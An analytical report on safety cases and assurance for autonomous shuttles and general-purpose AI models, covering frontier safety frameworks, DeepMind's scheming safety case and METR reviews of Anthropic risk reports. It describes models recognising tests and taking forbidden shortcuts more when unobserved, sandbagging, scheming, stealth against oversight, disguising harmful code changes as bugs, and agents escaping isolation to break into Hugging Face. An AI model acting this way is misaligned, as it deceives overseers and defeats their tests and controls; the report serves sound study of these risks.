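Adelard is most cautious about systems that continue to learn during operation. To approve one, assessors would need to know that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, and Adelard considers this "likely to be infeasible in most cases". It therefore assumes that developers finish training before deployment.

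### How the four sectors differ

| | Who must make the case | Control over the surroundings | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | The manufacturer, to an authority under type approval; in the US it certifies its own vehicle | Low: operating limits exclude some conditions, but other people use the road | New software versions, with reassessment where they affect the approval |
| Aviation | The applicant, to the aviation authority | Fairly high: controlled airspace, trained crews, regular maintenance | New versions after further approval; EASA's guidance excludes learning in flight |
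| Medicine | In the US the manufacturer, to the FDA; in England the manufacturer and the user each write a case | Mixed: trained staff, but varied patients and habits | In the US, planned changes within an authorised plan |
| UK nuclear power | The site operator, to ONR | High: fences, trained staff and fixed procedures | Controlled modifications; Adelard considers continuous learning mostly infeasible to assure |

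Many of these differences depend on how much control the operator has over the surroundings. Adelard mentions autonomous vehicles that could carry nuclear material around a site. One might use the same detector as the shuttle, but its operator can close the road, send everyone indoors and drive at walking pace. The operator then needs far less evidence about how the detector responds to crouching people. The university can't fence off the road to the station, so the shuttle's manufacturer has to provide a better vehicle, narrower operating limits or a much stronger safety argument.

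The burden of proof matters most when outsiders lack evidence, as they did about Waymo's school bus fix. When a manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, the regulator has to request data while the cars are already on the road. Under European type approval, the authority can withhold approval until it gets the data. That is an advantage, but it also keeps vehicles off the road in the meantime, including some that would have been safer than the drivers they would replace.

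A ban on updates would keep the model in use identical to the one that was tested, but the model could still perform worse as its surroundings change. The stroke software may get worse when a hospital buys new scanners, and the shuttle may get worse when e-scooters become popular.

The shuttle's manufacturer could borrow the FDA's solution. It might agree in advance with the authority that it can retrain the detector on new images if the new version passes 300 fresh encounters in each kind of light, performs no worse on cyclists or crouching people, and runs in one shuttle for a month before the others get it. A change to the monitor or to how the shuttle predicts other traffic would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment. The authority would review fewer routine updates and could spend the time on the changes most likely to undermine the original argument.

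## Assurance for general-purpose AI models

The shuttle's manufacturer and the authority can agree on a list of tests because they know what the shuttle will be used for. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, has no fixed use. If the university bought access to one for all its staff, by the end of term a lecturer might be marking essays with it and the IT department might be using it to rewrite the software for the door locks.

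Row 17 of the shuttle's risk register started from a count of departures and of people crouching in front of the shuttle. Nobody can make an equivalent count for the model. Its developer doesn't know about the door locks, and the university may learn about them only when they fail. Analysts can assess declared uses, but staff will find new ones every week.

Operating limits are hard to state for the same reason, since even Khlaaf's operating domains for such models require somebody to define each use first. Isolating a model from other systems avoids this problem, but the isolation has to hold in practice. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

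### Models that recognise a test

The shuttle's brakes work the same way on a test track as on campus. Testers can rely on this consistency with almost any machine, but not with the newest AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

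This matters if the model then behaves differently. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that a closely related model, Claude Fable 5.2, does. On a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, the model did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a tester who ran the task only with that line would underestimate how often the model takes the shortcut by a factor of about five.

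The effect on a safety argument can be much larger. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test tasks without sabotaging any. By the rule of three, its sabotage rate on such tasks is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the model recognises 950 of the tasks as tests and would behave well in those whatever its tendencies, only the other 50 provide evidence about its tendencies. The testers don't know which 50 those are, and the bound rises to 6%.

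Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A safety case needs that estimate, because a model that notices tests but behaves the same would cause no difficulty.

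### Frontier safety frameworks

Because developers can't list everything people will do with a general model, they ask what it could do if someone misused it or if it worked against its developers. They set out the answers in frontier safety frameworks, which tie levels of capability to safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such frameworks.

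Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, works roughly like this:

1. The company names the areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research together with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.
2. In each of these areas it sets one or more "critical capability levels", the least a model must be able to do to cause severe harm if nobody adds safeguards.
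3. It tests a new frontier model before the first external release. Alert thresholds warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.
4. If a model reaches a critical level, the company adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and writes a safety case.
5. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before any external release. For AI research capabilities, it also decides before high-risk use inside the company.

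Google's framework follows the ISO 31000 cycle, with capabilities in place of hazards. This suits a general-purpose model, since a test of hacking ability is relevant whether the customer is a bank or a university. But like any risk register, the framework covers only the risks it lists. A model is acceptable under the framework if it reaches none of the capability levels, yet a model well below all of them could still break the university's door locks by mistake. Google leaves such risks to its other safety practices.

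Version 3.1 also adds lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". In the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomes the earlier warning but finds this definition vague and asks which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level.

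Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar table of thresholds but attaches different obligations to them:

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
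| Argument required | A safety case at each critical level | A "strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Published assessment | No regular report on overall risk | Risk Reports, with outside review in some circumstances |

Both companies also take account of their competitors. When DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are as capable and less protected, because its own model then adds little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for one release, but if five companies apply it to five similar models, each can conclude that its own model adds almost no risk while the total risk stays high.

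### What binds a company to its framework

Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework". Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. But it promises to follow them in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

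In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company was responsible for this. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. The episode also shows that a voluntary threshold does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

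Some checks exist inside the companies. Anthropic (2026) publishes a policy for reporting breaches of its framework and protecting the staff who report them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). The GovAI analysis found less detail in DeepMind's framework, which mentions escalation procedures but does not specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

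Laws bind the companies more firmly, but to fewer commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents to satisfy this law and the EU's rules, so SB 53 doesn't necessarily hold them to everything in their better-known frameworks. The companies also write most of the content of the documents they must comply with.

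Outsiders would struggle to notice a breach. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded its own verdict from February (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The February assessment had the same weakness as a shuttle safety case that assumes staff inspect the road every morning. The disclosure counts in favour of the reports, but it depended on the company finding the gap and choosing to publish it.

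A company can also do more than its framework requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The essay announcing the pause also proposes principles for legislation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company that pauses voluntarily can also end the pause, a weakness that legislation would address.

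### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case on "scheming" for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model schemes when it covertly pursues goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) is the best public examination of the safety case.

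The main claim is that the model, as deployed inside the company, could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Two branches support it:

| Branch | Claim | Support that DeepMind offers |
|---|---|---|
| What scheming takes | To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness | Published research and DeepMind's own threat modelling |
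| What the model lacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two | Tests on tasks that stand in for the real abilities |

Stealth here means a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness means its ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment. If both branches are true, the main claim follows.

DeepMind had good reasons for this design. Nobody knows how to prove that a model has the right goals, but an argument that it is incapable of serious harm doesn't require that proof. DeepMind based the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same skill to succeed.

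The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They read it separately first, so they wouldn't all settle on the same objections. Then they modelled the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson. They used Assurance 2.0, which the reviewer Robin Bloomfield helped develop, so the exercise is not an independent test of that method.

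### What the reviewers found

The reviewers first had trouble working out what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the case had supported a decision to deploy the model or was only research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research.

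They then used two accidents to challenge the first branch. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because people at both companies had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

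The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it does not quite qualify as a counterexample. The CrowdStrike outage clearly does, and it refutes the supporting claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

DeepMind could reply that a model can't rely on harmful changes getting through by accident. Suppose code review catches 99.9% of harmful changes. A model that submitted 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, but the reviewers would probably catch several of the others first and switch the model off. To keep trying, the model would have to make its failed attempts look like ordinary bugs. That takes some stealth, but not obviously as much as a top human has, especially if people check each change less carefully because the model writes so many. DeepMind's first branch therefore needs a lower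 threshold, and the tests would have to show that the model falls below it.

For the second branch, the reviewers applied the idea behind confirmation measures to the test results, but gave their answers in words because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped:

| | On DeepMind's own tasks | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Moderate support | Weak support |
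| The model lacks basic situational awareness | Moderate support | Weak support |

The drop from one column to the other arises because DeepMind's tests examined only the language model, one of eleven components in the reviewers' sketch of the deployed system. The others include memory, access to tools, safety monitors and the people who review the output. A model that shows little awareness of its situation in a short test may show much more in real use, when it can draw on its instructions and files. A shuttle developer who tested the detector only on a desk would have the same trouble supporting claims about how it performs on the road.

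The reviewers also object that DeepMind gave no proof that the model hadn't been "sandbagging", or doing badly on purpose. This threatens the structure of the second branch as well as its evidence. The branch looks robust because the model only has to lack one of the two abilities. If each set of tests had a 10% chance of missing the ability it looked for, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong only 1% of the time. But a model that recognised the tests could deliberately fail both sets, just as one dirty window affected both the shuttle's camera and its lidar. If there is a 5% chance of such sandbagging, the branch is wrong at least 5% of the time, however many tests there are.

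The case also may not stay true for long. It covers the model's immediate successors within four months. Situational awareness makes a model more useful as an agent, and so do planning and understanding what other people believe, which also help with stealth. DeepMind therefore has commercial reasons to build the abilities that the case relies on the model not having.

The review took three months, so if it had begun the day the case was published, it would have finished shortly before the case expired. It came out in April 2026, about a year after the case. Companies that want outside review to affect a release would have to involve the reviewers during development.

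DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review, but it has apparently not published a reply. The reviewers praise the company for publishing the case and its tests, and they describe the gaps as typical of the field. Their assessment is fair, since most developers have given critics much less to examine.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

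METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR could therefore check whether the redactions hid anything important, which the reviewers of DeepMind's case couldn't do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic's report generally presented its evidence clearly but could use further analysis in places.

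The third review, the most critical, examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. After seeing the changes Anthropic planned to make, METR still considered the conclusion inadequately supported (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)).

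METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of that evidence appeared only after the release, so it could not have justified releasing the model. If Opus 4.6 had been more capable than Anthropic thought, the same survey might have looked just as reassuring.

Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is structured more like an assurance case, with eight numbered claims about misalignment. One is that "threat modeling is sufficient", the same kind of side-claim as the claim that the shuttle's hazard list is complete. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim matters a lot because, if it is wrong, Anthropic considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company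 supports the claim partly with its own assessment of the models' behaviour, and it lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

This makes outside review more valuable, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator thezvi (2026). METR has also begun to compare companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it ran a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

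### Whether safety cases suit these models yet

People who want safety cases now can cite these reviews. Six part-time reviewers with almost no access found that a central premise of DeepMind's case was unsupported, and METR found that Anthropic had relied too heavily on a survey. The reviewers would have had much less to criticize if the companies had published only test scores and not their arguments. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want publishing such arguments to become standard, and under Anthropic's policy, outside bodies would decide which arguments are good enough.

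The opposing argument is that a safety case needs theories that connect its evidence to its claims, and that nobody has them for these models. In Assurance 2.0, a theory is a self-contained account of a method, including the conditions in which it works. Such a theory exists for the shuttle's stopping distance. A team that measures braking at 8 m/s can calculate the distance at 5 m/s without another test, and it knows that wet leaves will change the result. Nobody can make this kind of prediction about a model's behaviour. A measured shortcut rate of 7% on one task doesn't give the rate on another, and in peralice's experiment a single added sentence changed the rate fivefold.

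The reviewers of DeepMind's case did not check whether it applied established theories correctly, because it cited none. They concluded that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot by themselves give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. DeepMind itself acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

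Arguing more carefully won't fill this gap. A chain of seven claims needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and a claim with weak support from its tests falls far short of that. Engineers usually rely on runtime monitors when they don't understand a component, but monitors are also becoming less dependable for general-purpose AI models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

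The two sides mostly disagree about what a safety case is for. Safety cases already work for finding the weakest premise in an argument about a general-purpose model, and waiting for a theory before using them would mean releasing models with less criticism. But a safety case that rests mainly on behavioural tests can't yet justify approving a use where a mistake could be catastrophic. A company might also write a safety case to find weak premises, only for managers to read it as grounds for approval, as officials did with the Nimrod safety case.

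The university can act on that distinction without understanding the model. It can let staff use the model to draft essay feedback, because a lecturer reads the result. For the door locks, it can require a person to review every change and a mechanical handle that opens each door from the inside, whatever the software does.

Developers could also start collecting the evidence needed for a theory. Before each release, a company could publish how often it expects the model to take forbidden shortcuts in several kinds of real work, then compare its predictions with a sample of its logs three months later. The company would have a reason to trust its tests if it was repeatedly right about new kinds of work, and would at least know how far to discount them if it was wrong by a factor of five.
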